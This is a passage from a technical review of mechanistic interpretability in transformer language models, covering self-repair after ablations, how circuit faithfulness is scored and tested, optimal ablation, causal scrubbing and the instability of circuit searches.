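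Partial erasure and partial backup are just as hard to tell apart using only the total effect. If *x* is 2.0 and another component adds *f* = −0.7*x*, the output is 0.6, so removing *x* lowers the output by 0.6 instead of 2.0. This looks like 70% repair, even though no component has replaced any of *x*'s contribution. Direct effects in the intact model can help distinguish the two, because a component that erases has a negative direct effect before the ablation, while a dormant backup has none. McGrath and colleagues saw signs of both. After ablations at layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks that erased less. After ablations of earlier layers, more of it came from attention layers that increased their contribution.

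### Single heads on ordinary text

An attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one head at a time in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens from the text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They measured the logit of the correct next token and defined

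self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. This is the indirect effect again, and it is positive when later parts offset the loss of a helpful head.

A typical head matters on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda compared models by averaging over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many later-layer heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families showed self-repair, which was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head raised the correct logit, and on others the later components added to the damage. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M had a sizeable direct effect on many tokens, but this effect showed no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing whole layers caused some of the irregularity in earlier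 results, but ablating single heads gave no more regular results. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

They think partial repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would still rank at the top if their apparent effect were halved. The search is more likely to miss components near the cut-off, or components in tasks where repair is nearly complete, such as indirect object identification in GPT-2 small.

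### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Some of the repair involves no other component at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, and nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE

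If the correct token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss. This gain is proportional to the logit, so its size depends on which measure is used. With a logit difference of 3.56, as in the indirect object task, the same ratio restores only 0.07.

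Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream because components' outputs often point in similar directions. When a head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too, so removing one output shortens the sum. The replacement output comes from unrelated text and rarely restores the length. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the LayerNorm divisor fell on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

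In the Pythia models, attention heads and MLP blocks run in parallel within each layer, so only the normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda found repair even for these heads. Zero-ablating one of them sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's own contribution to that logit was positive.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, set negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 100% to 100%, and then averaged the results. Without the capping, the averages took extreme values. They also describe the figure as a share of all self-repair, although the calculation gives a share of the head's direct effect. They recommend treating the estimate as evidence that the mechanism exists and not as a precise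 measurement.

Later work found a smaller role for normalisation in other settings. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to normalisation. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on a closely matched prompt, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head's output does. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation divisor during an ablation, which removes this source of repair.

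### Erasure neurons and copy suppression

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the remaining repair to single neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP block and looked at the tokens where that block compensated most. The neuron that compensated most on a given token usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a weaker negative effect after the ablation. Such neurons normally erase part of the head's output, and they erase less once the head is ablated.

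A few neurons can account for a large response. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block offset at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. But the neurons involved vary with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last block change a little and that these changes mostly cancel. A layer whose total contribution stays the same may therefore still have changed in hundreds of neurons, which qualifies the finding that responses are confined to a few layers.

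Attention heads can also suppress predictions made by earlier components. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components favour repeating "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text remained.

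Copy suppression produces repair as a by-product. If an ablation removes the heads that predict a word, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the word's logit recovers some of the loss. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before (*x*) and after (*y*) the ablation. A head's share of the repair is its *y* − *x* divided by the sum of *y* − *x* over all later heads. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together account for 39% of the repair. This figure describes one task in one small model. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models, but did not measure its share of repair there.

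In the intact model, backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, whereas negative heads attend more. Ablating the name movers makes the backup heads attend more to the name and raise its logit. McDougall and colleagues edited the part of the name movers' output that points along the name's unembedding vector, and most backup heads barely reacted. Something else in that output must control them, but it is unclear what.

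### A response that exists before the ablation

In the toy model, self-repair turns on when *x* is missing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair only appears to switch on, and that an ablation releases a steady opposition that was already there. They tested this by gradually weakening a signal instead of deleting it.

In one study, researchers asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they called the core, that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict. They then varied the core's activation along a scale λ. At λ = 1, a core neuron has its normal activation, and at λ = −1, it has its activation on the partner statement. At λ = 0, its activation is halfway between the two and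 carries no information about which statement the model is reading. At each setting, they measured how much individual later units, mostly neurons and directions in the outputs of attention heads, contributed to the right verdict.

A backup that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues instead found approximately straight lines:

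*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning they opposed the core, and positive for the other 16. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper where a unit's incoming weights aligned with the core's outgoing weights (rank correlation 0.73), which suggests the slope reflects the model's wiring and not just the experiment.

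The formula can describe backup heads as well as erasure. If *own* is 1 and γ is −1, a unit contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is removed. Comparing only those two states makes the unit look like a backup that switches on after the ablation, although the same inhibition acts throughout. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers direct the backup heads' attention away from names in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small and found that seven of the ten heads the method could cover in the indirect object circuit followed the linear rule, all with negative slopes.

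The evidence for a universal rule is weaker than the evidence against a sharp switch. The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit the intermediate points, and the rule fails for disturbances well outside the normal range. They also selected units whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, and used only one task, which had a one-word answer. The ratio of 52 opposing units to 16 reinforcing ones is therefore weak evidence about networks in general.

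The scale helps explain why measured repair varies so much. Suppose a core neuron has activation 3 on one statement and 5 on its partner. Setting the neuron to zero on the first statement moves it away from the partner's value, to λ = 4, so the ablation exaggerates the signal it was meant to delete. On the partner statement, the same ablation gives λ = −4, which strongly reverses the signal. Mean ablation gives a λ close to 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 when the two activations are close together. An experimenter who applies one kind of ablation to many prompts may therefore be disturbing the network very differently on each one.

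### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared repair across model sizes on the indirect object task. They zero-ablated "retrieval heads", which attend from the last position to the right name, and divided the result into parts that add up exactly:

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

*H* is the fall in the logit difference, and *D* is the direct effect of the removed heads. *R* is how much less the copy-suppression heads suppress, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and *N* is the change due to the final normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the network restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression (*R*) contributed 0.32 and other components (*B*) contributed 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation (*N*).

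To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues removed a similar amount of direct effect from each of six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The table gives the results on 2,000 prompts that they had not used to choose the heads. A negative fall means the logit difference rose.

| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
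| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models overcompensated, while the three larger ones restored less than half of what was lost, partly because they have less suppression to release. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact 410-million-parameter model but by only 0.2 in the largest. The net response of the other heads also shrinks with model size. Backup heads still matter at 12 billion parameters, since the damage is worse when the main ones are prevented from reacting, but opposing changes elsewhere may cancel some of their contribution.

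The numbers look more like a drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline, but with one training run per size it is hard to tell which is correct. Gupta and colleagues report a similar trend in OPT, another family of open models. However, they studied only one task, and a 12-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the 72-billion-parameter one in which Qin and colleagues found critical neurons, so the trend might not continue at that scale.

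A small loss after an ablation doesn't necessarily mean that other components changed their output to compensate. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the effect of mean-ablating the five heads in each model that most strongly show the induction pattern. This removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the models' measured gain on repeated text, and the smallest losses were in two larger models, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. But five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, and the comparison doesn't control for how much direct effect was removed from each model. Other induction heads may also have been doing the same work before the ablation, in which case the loss could be small without any component changing its output.

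### Why models repair themselves

Models can learn to compensate for missing components without dropout, as the Chinchilla-type model did strongly. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, which rewards a network for not relying on any single part. Wang and colleagues suggested it to explain why training produces this compensation even though a model never loses a component in normal use. Dropout may still strengthen compensation in models such as GPT-2 that were trained with it.

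McGrath and colleagues propose a related cause, which they call natural dropout. If updates during training occasionally break a component, a network with backups would lose less performance. They present this as conjecture and do not test it. Evidence would have to come from training itself, such as components that fail for a time while others take over their function.

Another proposal is that repair follows from the way transformers build up their predictions. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream. Several heads can then do the same job, and a later head does it only if earlier ones have not. Rushing and Nanda note that backup name movers copy names in ordinary text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names in the indirect object task too. They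 also found that some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if the job were already done.

The same paper gives evidence against a general version of this hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that the network does not repair the loss of previous token heads or induction heads, and circuits such as the one for indirect objects depend on steps in a fixed order. The small losses from removing induction heads in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* do not show that the network repairs their removal, because redundancy alone could explain why the losses were small.

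Repair may also be a side effect of mechanisms that serve other purposes. Normalisation rescales the residual stream whether or not this offsets the ablation, and copy suppression is useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Gupta and colleagues suggest that in smaller models, the middle layers promote the answer too strongly and suppression then corrects the excess. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit difference rises above its final value before falling back. Across training checkpoints, the excess and the suppression broadly rise and fall together, which is consistent with their account but doesn't show that one causes the other.

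Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can also push a network into states that no input would produce, and that some apparent repair may be a meaningless reaction to those states. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size and position that are unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the content of the removed block and not just on the size of the disturbance, which is evidence against the simplest version of this concern.

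The training data may also affect how much later layers compensate for an ablation. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained identical small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequences. One kind had a hidden theme that governed the whole sequence and left clues in every segment, while the other had similar surface statistics but no shared theme. When the researchers ablated single heads, later layers compensated clearly in the models trained on themed sequences and hardly at all in the others. The difference was weaker with whole-layer ablations and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

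Rohweder and colleagues argue that separate heads learn to read separate clues to the same theme, so the remaining heads can cover for a missing one. Larger models trained on text from an artificial grammar also compensated, as did OLMo-1B, which was trained on natural language, but models trained on simple word-sequence statistics did not. This difference may partly reflect what the models had to repair, because the models that did not compensate also failed to develop induction heads. The theory also overestimates repair, since its theorem implies that removing one of these heads should not lower the correct token's score on average, whereas most of the repair measured in language models is partial.

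Training on a particular task can change how much repair occurs. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that as GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on the indirect object task, repair of head 9.9, a name mover, grew roughly in proportion to time until an abrupt shift. This result is preliminary and covers only one head, but tracking repair as it develops could help test the proposed causes. There is no comparable evidence yet that superposition, the use of overlapping directions to store more features than there are neurons, causes repair. McGrath and colleagues mention it only as an explanation that others have suggested.

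## Removing everything outside the circuit

It is hard to judge a component by removing it alone, because other components can compensate. In the standard test of a circuit, experimenters instead ablate everything outside it, so that outside components cannot compensate, and check how much of the behaviour survives.

An alternative is to denoise the circuit by restoring its normal outputs in an altered run. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored signal can then pass through connections outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit on a normal input confines the signal to the circuit, so it is the better test of whether the circuit is sufficient.

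### Scoring what survives

For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, researchers usually report the logit difference recovered:

recovered = 100 × (*c*_right − *c*_wrong) / (*m*_right − *m*_wrong)

Here *m* denotes the logits of the intact model and *c* the logits after removing the complement. At 100%, the circuit separates the two answers exactly as well as the intact model does. At 0%, it gives them equal logits, and a negative score means it gives the wrong answer the higher logit.

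With many prompts, one can average the logit differences first and then divide the circuit's average by the model's, or divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. The averages are 2.25 for the model and 2.0 for the circuit, which gives a score of 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The circuit therefore appears to fall short of the model under the first method and exceed it under the second. The second method is very sensitive to prompts on which the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2.0, that prompt alone scores 20,000%.

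The zero point is also a choice. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measure a circuit's performance *m* against two references, the model's performance *b* on normal inputs and *b*′ on altered ones:

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

On the indirect object task, the model scores both names about equally when given the altered sentences, so *b*′ is near zero and this score agrees with the simple ratio. The two differ on other tasks, such as the greater-than task, where the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should give a later year. The altered sentence has a start year ending in 01, which leads the model to give years too early for the original sentence. If performance is 0.8 on normal inputs and −0.4 on altered ones, a circuit that reaches 0.6 scores 75% by the simple ratio and 83% by the normalised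 one.

### The indirect object circuit under other methods

Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. To get this figure, they averaged the logit differences across prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the model's. They mean-ablated whole heads, leaving a head intact only at the token positions where, by their account, it contributes to the task. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different methods.

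Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Replacing the means with outputs from single three-name sentences lowered the scores, although the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads. Scores also fell when the experimenters ablated each component at all positions or at none, rather than at specific positions. The circuit scored higher the more three-name sentences Miller and colleagues used to compute the means. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

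The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions, because the hypothesis specifies both. Its median score was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues would have been less confident in the circuit, and might have included different edges, if they had used this version.

Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method. With mean ablation of whole heads, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Prompts in which the repeated name comes first scored consistently higher than those that begin with the indirect object. The 87% average therefore describes many individual prompts poorly. A circuit that contained the whole mechanism should track the model's behavior from prompt to prompt.

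Two other circuits were just as sensitive to the ablation method. One predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, in a small transformer with four attention layers. Under edge ablation, it performed much better with means than with resampled outputs. The other recalls which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8B. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, its accuracy across the three possible sports was about 33%, the chance rate. When they resampled the entire model, accuracy fell to 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and so favored a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with resampling. This doesn't refute its discoverers, who only wanted to locate the recall step, but it shows that resampling can add misleading information as well as remove the original signal.

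Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They conclude that the choice of method helps define the task the circuit must perform. Under mean ablation, the indirect object circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Under zero ablation, it would also need the components that determine that the next word should be a name.

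### Scores above 100%

A circuit that scores 120% is no more faithful than one that scores 80%, since both miss the model's behaviour by the same amount. A score above 100% means that the ablated parts, on balance, were lowering the logit difference. They could be components that suppress the right answer, or connections that bring in interfering information. Rescaling by the final normalisation may also contribute.

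A search that rewards performance will tend to leave out components that lower it. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues selected edges by the absolute size of their effect. Selecting only the edges that help would have produced circuits that perform better but omit components that matter because they hurt performance. The researchers suspect such components were omitted anyway on one task, naming the category a word belongs to, where a circuit built from approximate scores matched the full model and circuits built from the exact scores did not.

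Averaging over prompts can hide a circuit's errors. A circuit that recovers 40% of the model's logit difference on half of the prompts and 160% on the other half can average 100% without matching the model on any prompt. One remedy is to compare the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's on each prompt, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Overshooting then counts as an error, and errors on different prompts cannot cancel.

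### Choosing the replacement value

Much of the sensitivity comes from the arbitrary value that stands in for each missing output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose to choose this value by optimisation. They replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

*a*\* = argminₐ E[*L*(*M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*))]

*M*(*X*) is the intact model's prediction on input *X*, and *M*(*X*, *a*) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at *a*. The loss *L* measures how far apart the two predictions are, and the expectation E is over the inputs of the task. There is no formula for *a*\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

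Their argument distinguishes two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or contradicts what the other components carry, putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. Replacing a component's output with a constant removes all its information about the particular input, whichever constant is used. If one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing. Resampling draws the replacement at random, independently of the input, so its expected damage is an average over many constants and can't be less than that of the least damaging one.

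For the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. If the argument holds, most of the damage measured with the other three methods came from the replacement values.

Li and Janson then applied optimal ablation to complements. They searched for circuits with each kind of ablation and compared the best ones by KL divergence from the full model. With 1,000 edges, the best circuit's divergence under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation also made Wang and colleagues' circuit, which they had assembled by hand from a detailed study of the heads' roles, look close to the best available. Under the older methods, Li and Janson found smaller circuits with about 85%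 less divergence than the hand-made one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

Optimal ablation gives lower loss by definition, so the lower loss is not independent evidence for the method. Gradient descent also fits the constants to the task, so they can supply any information that holds for all of the task's inputs, such as that a name is expected. The ablated complement may therefore still contribute to the task, as it can under mean ablation, and with better-tuned values. Optimal ablation removes the arbitrary choice of value, but researchers must still choose the task inputs and the loss, and those choices determine what counts as information.

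### Testing a circuit against chance

A score of 87% has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. A circuit fails if the data show that it wins on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of inputs.
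- Independence: once the circuit has gone, the remaining network's score on an input should be statistically independent of the intact model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out what an irrelevant edge does, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its edges and recorded the change, up to 10,000 times per circuit.

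Two circuits in compiled models, whose workings are known in advance, passed all three. Circuits that researchers had found in trained models did worse.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, small transformer | fails | passes | passes |
| Python documentation, small transformer | fails | fails | passes |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | fails | fails | fails |
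| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fails | fails | fails |

The independence test most directly concerns the components outside a circuit. When independence fails, those components still carry information that helps predict how well the model performs. That information could be part of the mechanism, or it could be incidental, for example if certain names are easier for every part of the network. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

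The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model, but ignores by how much. A circuit that recovered 101% on every prompt would fail, while one that alternated between 0% and 200% would pass, so failing is weaker evidence against a circuit than it sounds. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

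The failures of minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. These circuits therefore include edges that the behaviour does not need. The independence test suggests that they also leave out relevant ones.

Two less strict tests compare a circuit with random ones. All four circuits were more faithful than much larger random circuits, and the two in GPT-2 small beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But a random circuit of that size nearly always lacks something essential. If a task needed 100 particular edges and each had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, all of them would be present about once in 38,000 draws. The comparison shows that these circuits are not arbitrary collections of edges, but it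 falls far short of showing that they are complete.

The second lenient test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random set of edges. It does when the random set has the same size and comes from the complement. But Shi and colleagues also found that, for the two GPT-2 circuits, resampling only the circuit damaged faithfulness more than resampling the entire model, an anomaly that disappeared with zero ablation. A plausible explanation, based on Li and Janson's distinction, is that part of the damage from knocking out a circuit is spoofing. When every component receives the altered input, their activations are consistent, whereas a resampled circuit inside an intact complement produces contradictory signals.

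### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit's parts suffice for a behaviour, but not whether each part has been described correctly, so a circuit could pass even if the descriptions of all its heads were wrong.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, its outputs on 4 and 18 should be interchangeable. The experimenter therefore replaces activations inside the circuit with activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, replaces those outside the circuit with activations from randomly chosen inputs, and checks whether the network's behaviour persists. Replacements are made separately along each path from input to output, so one component can receive different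 substitutes on different paths. Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of induction in a small language model and of a network that checks whether parentheses balance.

The extra strictness makes the method harder to use, because the experimenter needs a precise claim about every part and the number of paths quickly becomes unmanageable in deep networks. Wang and colleagues' path patching is a related but simpler method that tests only whether a connection matters, not what information it carries.

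Causal scrubbing can also accept false explanations. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports tests on artificial networks for which the right explanation was known. The method accepted correct explanations and could measure how wrong an incorrect one was, but it also accepted some incorrect ones. This happened when the replacements improved the network's output on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average loss unchanged. The same cancellation affects the logit difference recovered, and again only an input-by-input comparison would reveal it. The method also cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs for all inputs, even if one describes the internal steps in more detail.

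### Several circuits for one task

These tests all evaluate whether a single circuit is good enough. If a different circuit would pass equally well, which components count as inside or outside depends partly on which circuit the search happened to find.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for such alternatives in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a copying task in which each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran the search three times per condition with fresh words, producing 75 circuits.

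Their search method, ACDC, starts from the full network and resample-ablates its edges one by one, permanently removing each edge whose ablation hardly changes the output. In the largest model, the resulting circuits kept about 3% of the edges. In every model but the smallest, the circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In all 75 cases, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero or within half a percentage point of it.

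Three searches in the largest model, all using words of the same frequency, found circuits that had only 21 to 27% of their edges in common. Yet a circuit from one search did about as well on another search's prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the edges found for only one frequency band and added them to a core that all conditions shared. These edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own, which suggests that they aren't specialized for rare or common words. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the circuits' accuracy in all models but the smallest.

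The circuits are not all fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 72% on rare ones. The rare-word circuits are somewhat larger, which may explain the gap. The evidence also comes from only one artificial task and one family of models. It shows that the search is unstable and that many edge sets pass the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether the model contains several independent routes, any of which could do the task alone. Removing one circuit stops the copying, which suggests that the routes share essential steps.

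Source-level evaluation can hide the fact that a circuit lacks edges it needs. Bayat Makou and colleagues use this term for the common practice of keeping every outgoing connection of a head or block that has at least one edge in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the core shared by all five conditions both ways. In the largest model, its accuracy was about 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level, because source-level evaluation restored edges that the core needed but lacked. In the smallest model, source-level evaluation inflated accuracy by 0.22.

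Miller and colleagues had found the reverse for the indirect object circuit, where keeping fewer connections raised the score. The two results are compatible. Extra connections raise a score when they help with the task and lower it when they interfere, so neither level of scoring always gives the higher result. Edge-level scoring is preferable because it tests the circuit that the researchers claim to have found.

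### What "outside the circuit" means

When two edges are redundant, a search like ACDC discards the first one it tests because removing it does no damage. It then keeps the other, which has become indispensable. The finished circuit therefore includes only one of the edges, even though the intact model used both. When many edges each contribute a little, small differences between sets of prompts can determine which ones fall below the threshold.

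A component outside the circuit may still play a role in the behaviour. It may duplicate a component inside the circuit, oppose the behaviour, or supply a constant that the replacement value preserves. Complement ablation shows that the behaviour, as far as the score measures it, can survive without the input-specific signals from all the outside components together. An ablation inside the circuit may therefore have effects outside it without any surprising long-range mechanism, because an outside component may have been doing the same job all along. Another run of the search might have included that component in the circuit.

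The overlap between two circuits is an equally unreliable guide to their function. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits in GPT-2 small on each other's tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category shared 58% of their combined heads and blocks, but the category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit achieved 0.2 on categories. Single edges can also be decisive. In a grammar task, one fast search method missed the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, and its circuits were useless until they contained about 1,000 edges.

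Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search at least three times, keeping the edges that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on the other conditions' prompts before treating a structural difference as meaningful. This requires a lot of compute. Their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, in models that are small by current standards.

There is less evidence from larger models, and most of it concerns attention heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, which found that several parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at once during step-by-step reasoning. A search of such a model would have many equivalent edges to choose between. Faster search methods estimate the effect of each ablation from gradients, which makes it feasible to search larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that one of these methods, Hanna and colleagues'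 EAP-IG, had the best average result on MIB, a 2025 benchmark of circuit discovery. In their own copying task, however, on models with 160 million parameters or more, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG needed three to five times as many edges to become comparably faithful, so some of what its smaller circuits leave out is clearly needed for the task.

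## Removing several components together

Removing components one at a time can miss those that compensate for each other. To find them, researchers remove several components in the same run and compare the damage with the damage from removing each one alone.

### When effects do not add up

Suppose a component reads two inputs, *a* and *b*. Both equal 1 in the intact network, and removing an input sets it to 0. The table shows how far the output falls under three rules for combining the inputs.

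| Rule | Intact output | Remove *a* | Remove *b* | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: max(*a*, *b*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND: *ab* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: *a* + *b* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. If the output is an OR of two active inputs, removing either one alone changes nothing, so single removals don't reveal that the output depends on them. If it is an AND, removing either one eliminates the output, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice. The single effects add up to the joint effect only when the output is a plain sum of the inputs.

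A positive interaction can come from two copies that are always active or from a main component with a dormant backup. If *b* contributes only when *a* is missing, the output is *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*, which gives the same outputs as OR for inputs of 0 and 1. The two cases therefore produce the same row in the table. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at what *b* contributes in the intact network.

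With more components, the interaction generalises to sets of any size. Let *E*(*S*) be the loss from removing the set *S*, with *E* = 0 for the empty set. The interaction of a set *T* is

*I*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*R*|) *E*(*R*)

where the sum runs over all subsets *R* of *T*, and |*T*| is the number of components in *T*. For a single component this is just its own effect. For a pair it is *E*(*ab*) − *E*(*a*) − *E*(*b*), as in the table. For three components it is

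*I*(*abc*) = *E*(*abc*) − *E*(*ab*) − *E*(*ac*) − *E*(*bc*) + *E*(*a*) + *E*(*b*) + *E*(*c*)

*E*(*S*) is exactly the sum of *I*(*T*) over all non-empty subsets *T* of *S*. The loss from removing three components is therefore the sum of three single effects, three pair interactions and one three-way interaction.

Testing pairs of components is not always enough. If any one of three inputs suffices for the output, removing one or two of them does no harm, and the entire loss appears in the three-way interaction term. The four critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct are close to a four-way case, since masking all four broke the model but masking any three had little effect.

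Interactions also depend on the measure. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and nothing else contributes. Removing one head lowers the difference by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so there is no interaction. But if only these two answers are possible, the probability of the right one falls from 98% to 88% with one head removed and to 50% with both removed. The single effects are then 10 points each and the joint effect is 48, so the interaction is +28 points. The two independent heads look redundant on this measure only because probability levels off near 100%.

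### What the completeness test found

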